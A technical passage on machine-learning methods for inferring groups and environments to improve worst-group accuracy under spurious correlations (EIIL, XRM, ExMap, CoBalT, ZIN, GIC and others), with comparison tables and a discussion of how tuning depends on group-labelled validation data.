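A new model then trains on the two environments, with either the IRM penalty or group DRO. With group DRO, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% when group DRO used the true groups. On CivilComments it rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true groups. For that larger dataset, Creager and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a faster rule that separated the reference model's mistakes from its correct predictions. Just Train Twice divides the data the same way, but group DRO keeps adjusting the weights during training. Creager and colleagues used validation group labels to choose hyperparameters on CivilComments.

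Inferred environments can work better than supplied ones. In a coloured-digit task, colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training environment, 90% of the other and 10% of the test set. A quarter of the labels were random errors, so a model that recognised the shapes perfectly would score only 75%. Test accuracy was 13.8% for ERM, 65.5% for IRM with the supplied environments, and 68.4% for IRM with EIIL's environments. For a given colour, the average label differed by only 0.1 between the supplied environments. An ideal split would raise this difference to 1, giving invariant learning a much stronger signal.

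EIIL generalised poorly when its reference model was not biased. With label errors below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so ERM learned the shapes and its mistakes no longer identified the images with unusual colours. EIIL still did well in this setting with a reference model that Creager and colleagues had programmed to use only colour. On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference model gave better environments than a fully trained one.

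### Mistakes on held-out halves

Methods that rely on a reference model's training errors depend on stopping its training at the right time. Cross-risk minimization (XRM), from *Discovering environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by training two networks on separate random halves of the data, so that each can make predictions on examples it has not trained on.

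When one network is confidently wrong about such an example, the other learns to imitate the mistake. For instance, if a network that relies on the background classifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, the other learns the same answer, which strengthens the shortcut in both. XRM assigns examples to environments according to the final mistakes across the two halves. It also infers environments for the validation set, so tuning requires no group labels.

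XRM assumes that networks learn the misleading feature more readily than the reliable one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on images where shape and colour both predicted the label in training, but only one remained reliable at test time. The two columns for each case show results with a weaker and a stronger reliable feature.

| | Shape reliable, weaker | Shape reliable, stronger | Colour reliable, weaker | Colour reliable, stronger |
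|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37% | 67% | 75% | 85% |
| XRM | 71% | 82% | 40% | 57% |
| Best possible | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

XRM came close to the best possible accuracy when shape was reliable. When colour was reliable, ERM was already optimal, and XRM lowered accuracy by 28 to 35 points because it treated colour as the shortcut.

### Heatmaps and concepts

A network's features may encode information that doesn't affect its prediction, and clustering them can group examples by these irrelevant differences. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) therefore clusters heatmaps that show which pixels contributed to each prediction. It computes them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed.

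ExMap makes a heatmap for every validation image and clusters all the heatmaps together. Each combination of cluster and class label is an inferred group. Any method that accepts group labels can use these groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues mainly used deep feature reweighting. On Waterbirds, heatmaps from an ERM network might form one cluster where water is highlighted and another where trees are, which would separate the groups within each class.

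This approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.1% and 86.9% for deep feature reweighting with true labels. Just Train Twice scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with the inferred groups and 86.7% with true validation labels.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents CoBalT, a method that does not need a biased classifier. CoBalT first trains a network without class labels to divide each image into a few regions, such as a bird's body, trees or water. It matches each region's features to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary of concepts. An image can therefore belong to several concepts, and the same concept can occur in more than one class.

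To fill each place in a training batch, CoBalT picks a concept at random, then a class within that concept, and then an image. If *T<sub>c,y</sub>* is the set of images with concept *c* and label *y*, the probability of picking class *y* is

$$p_{c,y}=\frac{|T_{c,y}|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}|T_{c,y'}|^{-\lambda}}.$$

At λ = 1, the probability of picking a class is inversely proportional to its number of images with that concept, so the rarer class is picked more often. If one concept matched the land backgrounds in Waterbirds exactly, its 3,498 landbirds would have a combined probability of 1.6% and its 56 waterbirds 98.4%, which would reverse the correlation within the concept. Arefin and colleagues say they aim to represent the classes evenly, which the same weights would do if they applied to individual images.

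That would reverse the correlation within the concept. Arefin and colleagues say they aim to represent the classes evenly, which the same weights would do if they applied to individual images.

CoBalT's results depended on how Arefin and colleagues decided when to stop training:

| Stopping rule | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group, true validation labels | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| Worst group, inferred from concepts | 89.0% | 89.2% |
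| Average validation accuracy | 90.6% | 81.1% |

Concepts were a good substitute for true labels on both datasets, while average accuracy was a poor guide on CelebA. Arefin and colleagues expect the method to help less when the core and spurious features occupy the same part of an image, such as a digit and its colour. The method also works without predefined groups. On ImageNet photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds, it scored 80.1% with inferred groups, only slightly above ERM's 79.2%.

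### Starting from a few true labels

A developer with group labels on the validation set can use them to label the training set automatically. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, train classifiers to predict the spurious attribute, then run group DRO on the predicted groups. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the training set into *K* parts, and set aside some of the group-labelled data for checking.
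2. For each part, train an attribute classifier on the remaining group-labelled data and on the other *K* − 1 parts. On those parts, it learns from its own predictions wherever they are confident enough.
3. Use that classifier to predict the attribute for the part it did not train on.
4. Combine each predicted attribute with the known class label, and run group DRO on the whole training set.

The confidence threshold is fixed for the smallest group and adjusted separately for each of the others. Otherwise, confident predictions for the large groups could far outnumber the few for the smallest.

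Unlike the methods above, this one doesn't depend on a network preferring the shortcut, because people have specified the attribute. But it can't find an attribute that nobody has labelled. It may need few labels. In Ghosal and Li's experiments with predicted groups, using only 5% of the validation labels lowered worst-group accuracy by about one point or less.

### Separating the grouping from the training

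The table compares worst-group accuracies for the methods that infer groups without training on true group labels. The XRM figures are the ones Arefin and colleagues quote, and the CoBalT figures come from runs that used inferred groups to decide when to stop training.

| Method | Signal | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | feature clusters | no | 76.2% | 53.7% |
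| NSF | distance from class averages | no | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| NCT | repeated mistakes | no | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| SPARE | early outputs | yes | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| EIIL | reference model's mistakes | yes | 78.7% | – |
| XRM | mistakes on held-out halves | no | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| ExMap | heatmap clusters | no | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| CoBalT | concepts | no | 89.0% | 89.2% |

These scores can't be used to rank the signals, because the methods also train their final classifiers differently. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by combining GEORGE's feature clustering with deep feature reweighting. This combination reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, about one point below ExMap on each. Most of ExMap's apparent lead over GEORGE therefore comes from retraining the last layer on validation data rather than from using heatmaps.

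In a similar experiment with SPARE on Waterbirds, both the inferred groups and the training method affected worst-group accuracy. Group DRO reached 87.6% with SPARE's clusters but 76.2% with GEORGE's, so SPARE's clusters were probably better. Replacing group DRO with SPARE's own sampling raised accuracy to 91.6%. Balancing the true groups reached only 86.3% in the same paper, so more accurate grouping cannot explain SPARE's advantage over that method.

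Published baselines also vary too much for small differences to be informative. Yang and colleagues list 83.5% for EIIL on Waterbirds. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists 87.3% and attributes it to Creager and colleagues, whose own results table gives 78.7%.

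## When inferred groups can be trusted

Any method that infers groups needs some assumption about which feature is the shortcut, because training examples and class labels alone aren't enough to identify it. If the assumption is wrong, the method can treat the core feature as the shortcut and do worse than ERM.

### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with an example that has two features. Suppose 10,000 images of handwritten digits come from two environments of equal size. Over the whole dataset, the digit's shape matches the label in 75% of images and its colour in 85%. Either feature could be the stable one, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in both environments:

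| Label matches | Shape stable, environment 1 | Shape stable, environment 2 | Colour stable, environment 1 | Colour stable, environment 2 | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

If shape is the stable feature, it matches the label in 75% of images in both environments, while colour matches in 80% of one and 90% of the other. If colour is stable, it matches in 85% of both, while shape matches in 80% of one and 70% of the other. A developer who has only the pooled images sees the same rates in both cases, 75% for shape and 85% for colour. But if the spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of new images, a classifier that used colour would be 10% accurate if shape is the stable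 feature and 85% accurate if colour is.

Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that whenever data contain a spurious feature, exactly the same distribution could have come from another process in which that feature is stable. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two processes, since the proof already assumes the distribution is known exactly.

They then built a coloured-digit dataset for each case and measured test accuracy after the spurious feature's match rate had dropped to 10%:

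| Method | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the stable feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did well when shape was the stable feature but failed when colour was. Among the methods not given the stable feature, only IRM did well in both cases, and it had the environment labels.

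### Information that identifies the shortcut

Environment labels resolve the ambiguity in the example because they show which feature's match rate changes between environments. With 5,000 images per environment, the 10-point difference in colour's match rate has a standard error of only 0.7 points.

Developers without environment labels may have other information about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this auxiliary information *Z* to divide the data into environments. It looks for the division ρ(*Z*) that makes spurious features look most unstable, and trains a classifier to avoid unstable features. Let *H*(*Y* | ·) be the uncertainty that remains about the label, *X<sub>v</sub>* the stable features and *X<sub>s</sub>* any one spurious feature. The method needs two conditions:

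$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho,$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho.$$

*Z* must add no information about the label once the classifier has the stable features, but it must reveal a change in how each spurious feature relates to the label. In the shape-stable example, knowing the environment lowers uncertainty about the label given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits and leaves uncertainty given shape unchanged.

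Lin and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient when the classifier selects from a fixed list of features. Their proof does not cover features that a deep network learns.

A variable that directly causes the label, or results from it, breaks the first condition. So does assigning each example freely to an environment, as EIIL does. In the digit example, an algorithm could put the 7,500 images whose shape matches the label in one environment and the remaining 2,500 in a second. Shape would then look completely unstable, even if it were the stable feature.

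On a CelebA task where the label was smiling and the spurious attribute was gender, ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN also scored 47.6% with one other face annotation as auxiliary information, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM scored 75.0% using the gender labels. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones". Smiling probably makes cheekbones more prominent, so this choice may not strictly meet the first condition.

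### Relying on what the network learns first

Without such information, most methods assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, or relies more on the shortcut. A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows how EIIL performs when this assumption holds less well. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the spurious feature's match rate changed over time. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test environments.

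| Average match rate of spurious feature | ERM | EIIL | ZIN, using time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% |
| 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% |

When the core feature was the better predictor, EIIL did 40 points worse than ERM. When Lin and colleagues lowered the core feature's match rate to 80%, EIIL beat ERM at all three settings. This matches the coloured-digit results of Creager and colleagues.

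A weak correlation makes the assumption harder to satisfy. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, the spurious feature needs to be only slightly stronger than the core feature when the majority groups make up 95% of the data, as in Waterbirds. It must be more than twice as strong when they make up 75%, and more than five times as strong when they make up 60%. The theory treats both strengths as unknown, so a developer can't check the condition before training.

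Training the reference model until it classifies every example correctly causes a different failure. Just Train Twice then has no mistakes to upweight, and EIIL has no basis for a split, because all the terms *g<sub>i</sub>* in its objective are negative and

$$\left|\sum_i q_i g_i\right|+\left|\sum_i(1-q_i)g_i\right|=\left|\sum_i g_i\right|$$

for every assignment *q*. All possible splits therefore score the same. Kumar's blur test is designed for fully trained networks, but preliminary experiments suggest that it works less well on earlier checkpoints, so it too depends on how far training has gone.

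### Shortcuts that take longer to learn

A shortcut can be easier than the core feature and still take a while to learn. To study this, Joshi, Xue and colleagues built two versions of a dataset, SpuCoSun, described in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023). The task is to recognise four types of scene, and the spurious attribute is an object that an image generator added. In the fast version, the object paired with recreational scenes is always a golf ball. In the slow version it can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, which takes the network longer to learn. Each type of scene appears with its usual kind of object in 98.5% of training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy after tuning on group-labelled validation data.

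| Method | Training groups | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | true | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | true | 64.7% | 65.5% |

With the slow shortcut, Just Train Twice lost 8 points and SPARE lost 4, while balancing the true groups gained more than 5. Joshi and colleagues found that the inference methods put more minority examples into majority groups in this version, presumably because the early network already used the scene as well as the object. They conclude that slow shortcuts are harder for methods that infer groups. EIIL, however, did slightly better with the slow shortcut and matched group DRO with true groups.

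Qiu and colleagues tested harder cases, in which the shortcut was nearly as complex as the core feature. One dataset joined photographs of cats or dogs, which determined the label, to photographs of trucks or cars, which matched it 95% of the time. They measured the overlap between the inferred minority *A* and the true minority *B* as

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The best overlap for Just Train Twice and SPARE was below 0.5 on this dataset and on a synthetic one. Upsampling the inferred minority did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 53% and 42% respectively. Delzer and Bender likewise found that groups inferred by spectral relevance analysis became less accurate as the misleading feature became more complex.

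However, worst-group accuracy can improve even when the overlap is low. On Waterbirds, the error set of Just Train Twice had an overlap of only 0.31 with the true minority groups, but worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points, partly because the extra waterbirds on water also weakened the correlation.

### What grouping errors cost

Grouping errors affect training methods differently. If a share π of an inferred group consists of true minority examples, its average loss is

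$$L=\pi L_{\min}+(1-\pi)L_{\mathrm{maj}}.$$

If minority examples make up a third of an inferred group (π = 1/3), with a loss of 1.6 against 0.1 for the majority examples, the group's average loss is only 0.6. Group DRO may then prioritize another group, whereas balancing gives this one a fixed share of the training draws. Kumar argues that missing a minority example does more harm than wrongly including a majority one. The blur test achieved most of the gain from true labels with a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%, but Kumar did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

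Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, compared three sources of inferred groups while keeping the final training method the same. Their own method, GIC, uses a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups. It trains a classifier whose output *ŝ* should predict the label *y* in the training data but have a different relation to it in the comparison data:

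$$\min\ \mathrm{CE}(y,\hat s)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\mathrm{train}}(y\mid\hat s)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{comp}}(y\mid\hat s)\right).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and γ sets the balance between them. Suppose the classes are equal in size and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but 50% of the comparison images. The divergence is 0.49 if *ŝ* follows the background and zero if it follows the bird. The comparison data thus provide the kind of extra information that Lin and colleagues argue is needed.

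Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then on CelebA. GIC used a validation set with class labels as its comparison data.

| Source of groups | Group DRO | Subsampling | Upsampling | Selective mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.6% / 77.2% | 79.4% / 78.5% | 83.8% / 81.5% | 82.1% / 80.6% |
| EIIL | 77.2% / 81.7% | 81.9% / 82.8% | 81.3% / 84.8% | 85.7% / 84.9% |
| GIC | 80.2% / 82.1% | 83.5% / 86.1% | 84.1% / 87.2% | 86.3% / 89.4% |
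| True labels | 89.9% / 87.2% | – | – | 89.2% / 89.3% |

Of the inferred groups, GIC's gave the best results in every column, though some leads are within the variation between runs. Group DRO still scored almost 10 points lower on Waterbirds with GIC's groups than with true labels. With ERM's groups, Waterbirds results ranged from 75.6% to 83.8% depending on the training method, so the method mattered about as much as the source of the groups.

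Selective mixup trains on blends of images, such as two blond people with different values of the spurious attribute. On CelebA, it performed as well with the groups GIC inferred as with the true group labels. Han and Zou suggest that GIC's mistakes may have helped. Of the CelebA images GIC misclassified, 91.7% showed short-haired women whom it had labelled as men. Blending a long-haired woman with a short-haired one can still weaken the link between blond hair and typically female features. The same mistakes harm subsampling and upsampling, because they put more blond women into the group inferred to be blond men.

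Han and Zou describe GIC as needing no additional information, and suggest resampling the training set based on ERM's mistakes when no comparison data are available. The inferred groups can then only be as reliable as those mistakes, so the method again depends on the assumption about what ERM learns. They also used validation group labels to decide when to stop training the final model.

### Group labels for part of the data

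Giving some training examples group labels shows which attribute is spurious, but leaves few minority examples with labels. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, kept about 10% of the group labels on four datasets. On Waterbirds, this left 508 labelled images, only five of them from the smallest group.

Their method, Worst-off DRO, doesn't guess the missing labels, partly because the groups may be sensitive personal information. It considers every assignment *ĝ* that agrees with the known labels and roughly matches the expected group proportions *p<sub>j</sub>*, and trains against the worst one:

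$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat g}\ \max_j\ \frac{\sum_i\hat g_{ij}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i\hat g_{ij}},\qquad \left|\frac1N\sum_i\hat g_{ij}-p_j\right|\le\epsilon.$$

Here *ĝ<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of example *i* assigned to group *j*. If the true assignment is among those allowed, this objective is at least as high as the true group DRO objective, so lowering it limits the true worst-group loss. The table gives minority-group accuracy. Adult is a census dataset for predicting income.

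| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| Group DRO, all labels | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

Discarding the unlabelled examples made group DRO worse than ERM on three of the four datasets. Worst-off DRO beat ERM on all four but did much worse than group DRO with full labels.

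The guarantee is also loose for small groups. When the proportions come from *K* labelled examples, the chance that the estimate is off by more than δ is at most 2*e*<sup>−2*K*δ²</sup>. With 508 labels, keeping this bound below 5% requires a δ of about 6 percentage points, but waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data. The estimate also assumes that labels are missing at random, which fails if members of one group are more likely to withhold them.

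Training an attribute classifier on the labels may work better, judging by Ghosal and Li's results with 5% of the validation labels, but their validation set was more balanced and their training set-up differed.

### Checking inferred groups

A developer can start by looking at a random sample from each inferred group within a class. If the inferred minority group of landbirds contains mostly unusual species on ordinary land backgrounds, the algorithm has probably separated the birds by the core feature. Training on those groups could then increase reliance on the background. In CelebA, the developer might find that the groups follow hair length more closely than gender.

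Labelling a few of these examples gives an estimate of precision. For Kumar's 462 flagged Waterbirds images, 50 labels would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because only 71 of the 4,333 unflagged images are minority images. A random sample of 50 unflagged images would contain fewer than one minority image on average, and finding ten would take about 600 labels.

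Recall is easier to measure on a validation set with group labels and plenty of minority examples. Joshi and colleagues recommend running the inference method on such a set and checking how accurately it separates majority from minority examples. On three datasets, this accuracy correlated positively with the final model's worst-group accuracy, though less strongly for SPARE. They estimate that choosing group-inference settings this way takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to train a final model for every combination of settings.

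If dates, locations or other auxiliary information are available, the developer can also use them to split the examples into subsets and compare how often a suspected attribute matches the label in each. A match rate that changes across subsets suggests that the attribute is spurious, provided that the variable used to form the subsets doesn't affect the label or result from it. A constant rate doesn't rule out a spurious attribute, because the correlation may be the same in all the available data.

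## Tuning, and how far it depends on group-labelled validation data

Just Train Twice, automatic feature reweighting and several methods that infer groups use no group labels in training. Their published scores still depend on group labels, because researchers used labelled validation groups to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping epoch. They trained many candidate models, measured each one's accuracy on every validation group, and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.

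The number of candidates can be large. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and L2 penalty and three training lengths for the first model, and trained the final model for up to 300 epochs. If they evaluated the final model after every epoch, they had up to 2,700 candidates for each value of the upweighting factor λ.

Selecting by average accuracy would usually produce a different model. The Just Train Twice models that Liu and colleagues selected have lower average accuracy than ERM, so a developer who compared only averages would reject them.

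### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, first for average and then for worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
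| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for tuning, worst-group accuracy fell by 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA for Just Train Twice, by 34 and 53 for Learning from Failure, and by 14 and 28 for CVaR DRO. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training, and upweighting minority examples loses its effect under those conditions.

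All six scores tuned for average accuracy are below those of ERM tuned with group labels (72.6% and 47.2%), but the group labels gave ERM an advantage. The experiment did not include ERM tuned for average accuracy, so it does not show whether these methods help a developer who has no group labels at all.

Researchers can also use knowledge of the groups when they choose which hyperparameter values to try. For CVaR DRO on CelebA, Liu and colleagues added a value of α equal to the smallest group's share of the training data, and that value worked best. A developer without group labels would not know that share.

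### How many labelled examples tuning needs

Liu and colleagues then tuned Just Train Twice on random fractions of the validation sets. How reliable such tuning can be depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. If a model's true accuracy on a group is *p* and the validation set has *n* examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}.$$

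The smallest validation groups are the two waterbird groups on Waterbirds and blond men on CelebA. The table gives the expected size of the smallest group, the standard error at a true accuracy of 85%, and the worst-group test accuracy after tuning.

| Validation data kept | Waterbirds: smallest group | Standard error | Test result | CelebA: smallest group | Standard error | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
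| All | 133 | 3.1 points | 86.7% | 182 | 2.6 points | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 27 | 6.9 points | 84.0% | 36 | 6.0 points | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 13 | 9.9 points | 86.9% | 18 | 8.4 points | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 7 | 13.5 points | 76.0% | 9 | 11.9 points | 82.2% |

The paper's caption places the drop in accuracy at one twentieth on CelebA, but its figures show that drop on Waterbirds. The text is consistent with the figures, reporting that accuracy held up with 119 images on Waterbirds (a tenth) and 993 on CelebA (a twentieth).

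A drop on Waterbirds is unsurprising when the smallest group has about seven images. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 87% and 76% on that group and make independent errors. The worse model would score at least as well as the better one in about 43% of samples of seven images, but in only about 1% of samples of 133.

Sampling error does not explain everything, because tuning on nine blond men worked as well as tuning on 182. The identical CelebA scores in the first three rows suggest that the same model was selected each time, so the candidates may have differed enough for even a noisy measurement to separate them. Liu and colleagues report one score for each validation set size, so the scores of 84.0% and 86.9% on Waterbirds could also be partly due to luck.

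The evenly split Waterbirds validation set is unusually convenient because 133 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds on land. A random sample of the same size with the training proportions would contain only about 14, giving a standard error of 9.5 points for accuracy on that group. To get 133, a developer would have to collect and label about 11,400 images, or deliberately look for rare cases. Delzer and Bender's small, skewed validation sets had this problem.

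### Using the same labels to fit a last layer

A developer with group labels on the validation set can use them to fit a model as well as to tune it. Tuning uses the labels only to compute one score per candidate model, while deep feature reweighting (DFR) fits the last layer on the labelled examples themselves, so there is a case for using the labels for fitting.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compiles results for methods that had group labels on the same validation sets. Only DFR fitted parameters to those labels. Some of the scores come from earlier papers, and CivilComments uses the 16 overlapping groups.

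| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| EVaLS-GL | tuning | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% | 68.0% | 75.1% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| SELF | tuning | 91.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 66.0% | 70.7% |
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 79.5% | 69.3% | 72.6% |

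The closest comparison is between DFR and EVaLS-GL, Ghaznavi and colleagues' own method. Both fit a new last layer to validation examples, but EVaLS-GL chooses those examples by their loss instead of their group. DFR scored 3.5 points higher on Waterbirds, 3.7 on CelebA and 2.1 on CivilComments, and slightly lower on MultiNLI. Part of its lead may come from using the whole validation set for its final fit, whereas EVaLS-GL uses half.

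The exception is UrbanCars, where the task is to classify the type of car in a picture, and both the background and an additional object are misleading cues. The validation groups cover only one of these cues, so balancing the groups doesn't necessarily reduce reliance on the other.

In the benchmark study *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues ran three methods on CivilComments with five pretrained language models, once with group labels and once without. On average across the models, group labels raised worst-group accuracy by 2.1 points for ERM and 3.0 for Just Train Twice, both of which can use them only for tuning. DFR gained more, 5.1 points, because without group labels it could balance only the classes.

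When labels are very scarce, fitting a model to group-labelled data loses its advantage over using the data only for tuning, as Qiu and colleagues found with five labelled Waterbirds examples. Five were enough to tune automatic feature reweighting, but about 60 were too few for Just Train Twice, presumably because a poor choice of settings does less harm when only the last layer changes. On Waterbirds, group labels may not be worth collecting for either fitting or tuning, since LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining did about as well as DFR.

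### Selecting by worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is the lowest class accuracy, which needs only class labels. Yang and colleagues tested it as a stopping rule. They recorded validation scores throughout training for many methods on 12 datasets and found where each candidate rule would have stopped. They then compared the worst-group test accuracy at that point with the best that the same run reached.

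The table shows how many points each rule lost on average. CXR-Multisite, like CheXpert, consists of chest X-rays.

| Stopping rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert | CXR-Multisite | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest mean of class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
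| Highest average accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 30.9 | 8.2 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 model-selection rules on 10 of the 12 datasets. It beat average accuracy by the most on datasets with very unequal class sizes, such as CheXpert. In CelebA, for example, a model that predicts blond more often does better on the smaller class, blond people, and usually on blond men too, so the rule can favour the right model without any information about gender.

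Stopping on worst-class accuracy helps much less when class imbalance is not the main problem. In CXR-Multisite, about 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one source and about 90% of the healthy patients from another. A model can do well on both classes by recognising the source, and stopping on worst-class accuracy was only 1.3 points better than stopping on average accuracy.

The small loss on Waterbirds probably also depends on the evenly split validation set. The next table compares three classifiers on that set and on a hypothetical one with the same proportions as the training set. The ERM row uses the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported, and the last row is for an invented classifier with equal accuracy on every group.

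| Classifier | Worst group | Worst class, even backgrounds | Worst class, training proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| ERM | 72.6% | 84.5% | 95.1% |
| 90% accurate on every group | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Worst-class accuracy ranks the three classifiers correctly when backgrounds are evenly split, but it ranks the most robust one last when they follow the training proportions. The Waterbirds result therefore may not carry over to validation data that are as skewed as the training data.

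Tuning involves choosing hyperparameters as well as when to stop training. When Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy for both, methods lost less than two points on average compared with using validation group labels, but some lost far more. Just Train Twice scored 48.3% on CelebA with worst-class selection and 70.0% when they selected on the test groups. The 70.0% is an upper limit and varied widely between runs, but the gap is still large.

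### Selecting by inferred environments

Another option is to infer groups on the validation set and choose the model that performs best on its worst inferred group. GEORGE, XRM, CoBalT and, more recently, the neural classification tree use a form of this. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing only the source of the validation groups in their method.

Their method, environment-based validation and loss-based sampling (EVaLS), works as follows:

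1. Train a network by ERM, freeze its features, and split the validation set at random into a fitting half and a selection half.
2. Run EIIL on the selection half to divide it into two environments, and split each environment by class.
3. From each class in the fitting half, take the *k* examples with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest, and fit a new last layer to them with an L1 penalty.
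4. Repeat step 3 for different values of *k* and the penalty, and keep the layer with the highest accuracy on its worst environment.

The EVaLS-GL version uses true groups in the selection half. With inferred environments instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4% on Waterbirds and from 83.5% to 82.1% on UrbanCars, and rose from 84.6% to 85.3% on CelebA. All three changes are within or close to the variation between runs.

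This is a fairly easy selection problem. On Waterbirds, the search covered 135 combinations of *k* and the penalty, and the best and worst differed by only about 10 points of worst-group validation accuracy. The difference was 16 points on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars. The results for Just Train Twice suggest that choosing when to stop training a whole network can matter far more.

The benefit also varied with the method and with how environments were inferred. Each cell in the next table gives worst-group test accuracy with true validation groups, then with the substitute.

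| Method | Substitute for true groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS | EIIL environments | 89.4% / 88.4% | 84.6% / 85.3% |
| EVaLS | ERM network's right and wrong predictions | 89.4% / 82.1% | 84.6% / 48.4% |
| EVaLS | random classifier's right and wrong predictions | 89.4% / 88.7% | 84.6% / 78.1% |
| DFR | EIIL environments | 92.9% / 92.2% | 88.3% / 85.6% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | EIIL environments | 90.4% / 82.6% | 82.0% / 72.5% |

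Automatic feature reweighting lost 8 to 10 points with the same kind of environments that worked well for EVaLS. Splitting the CelebA validation set by the ERM network's mistakes left EVaLS no better than ERM, which scored 47.4%. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute this failure to mislabelled or corrupted images. Such images are also among the mistakes, so the rule can favour a model that predicts the wrong labels.

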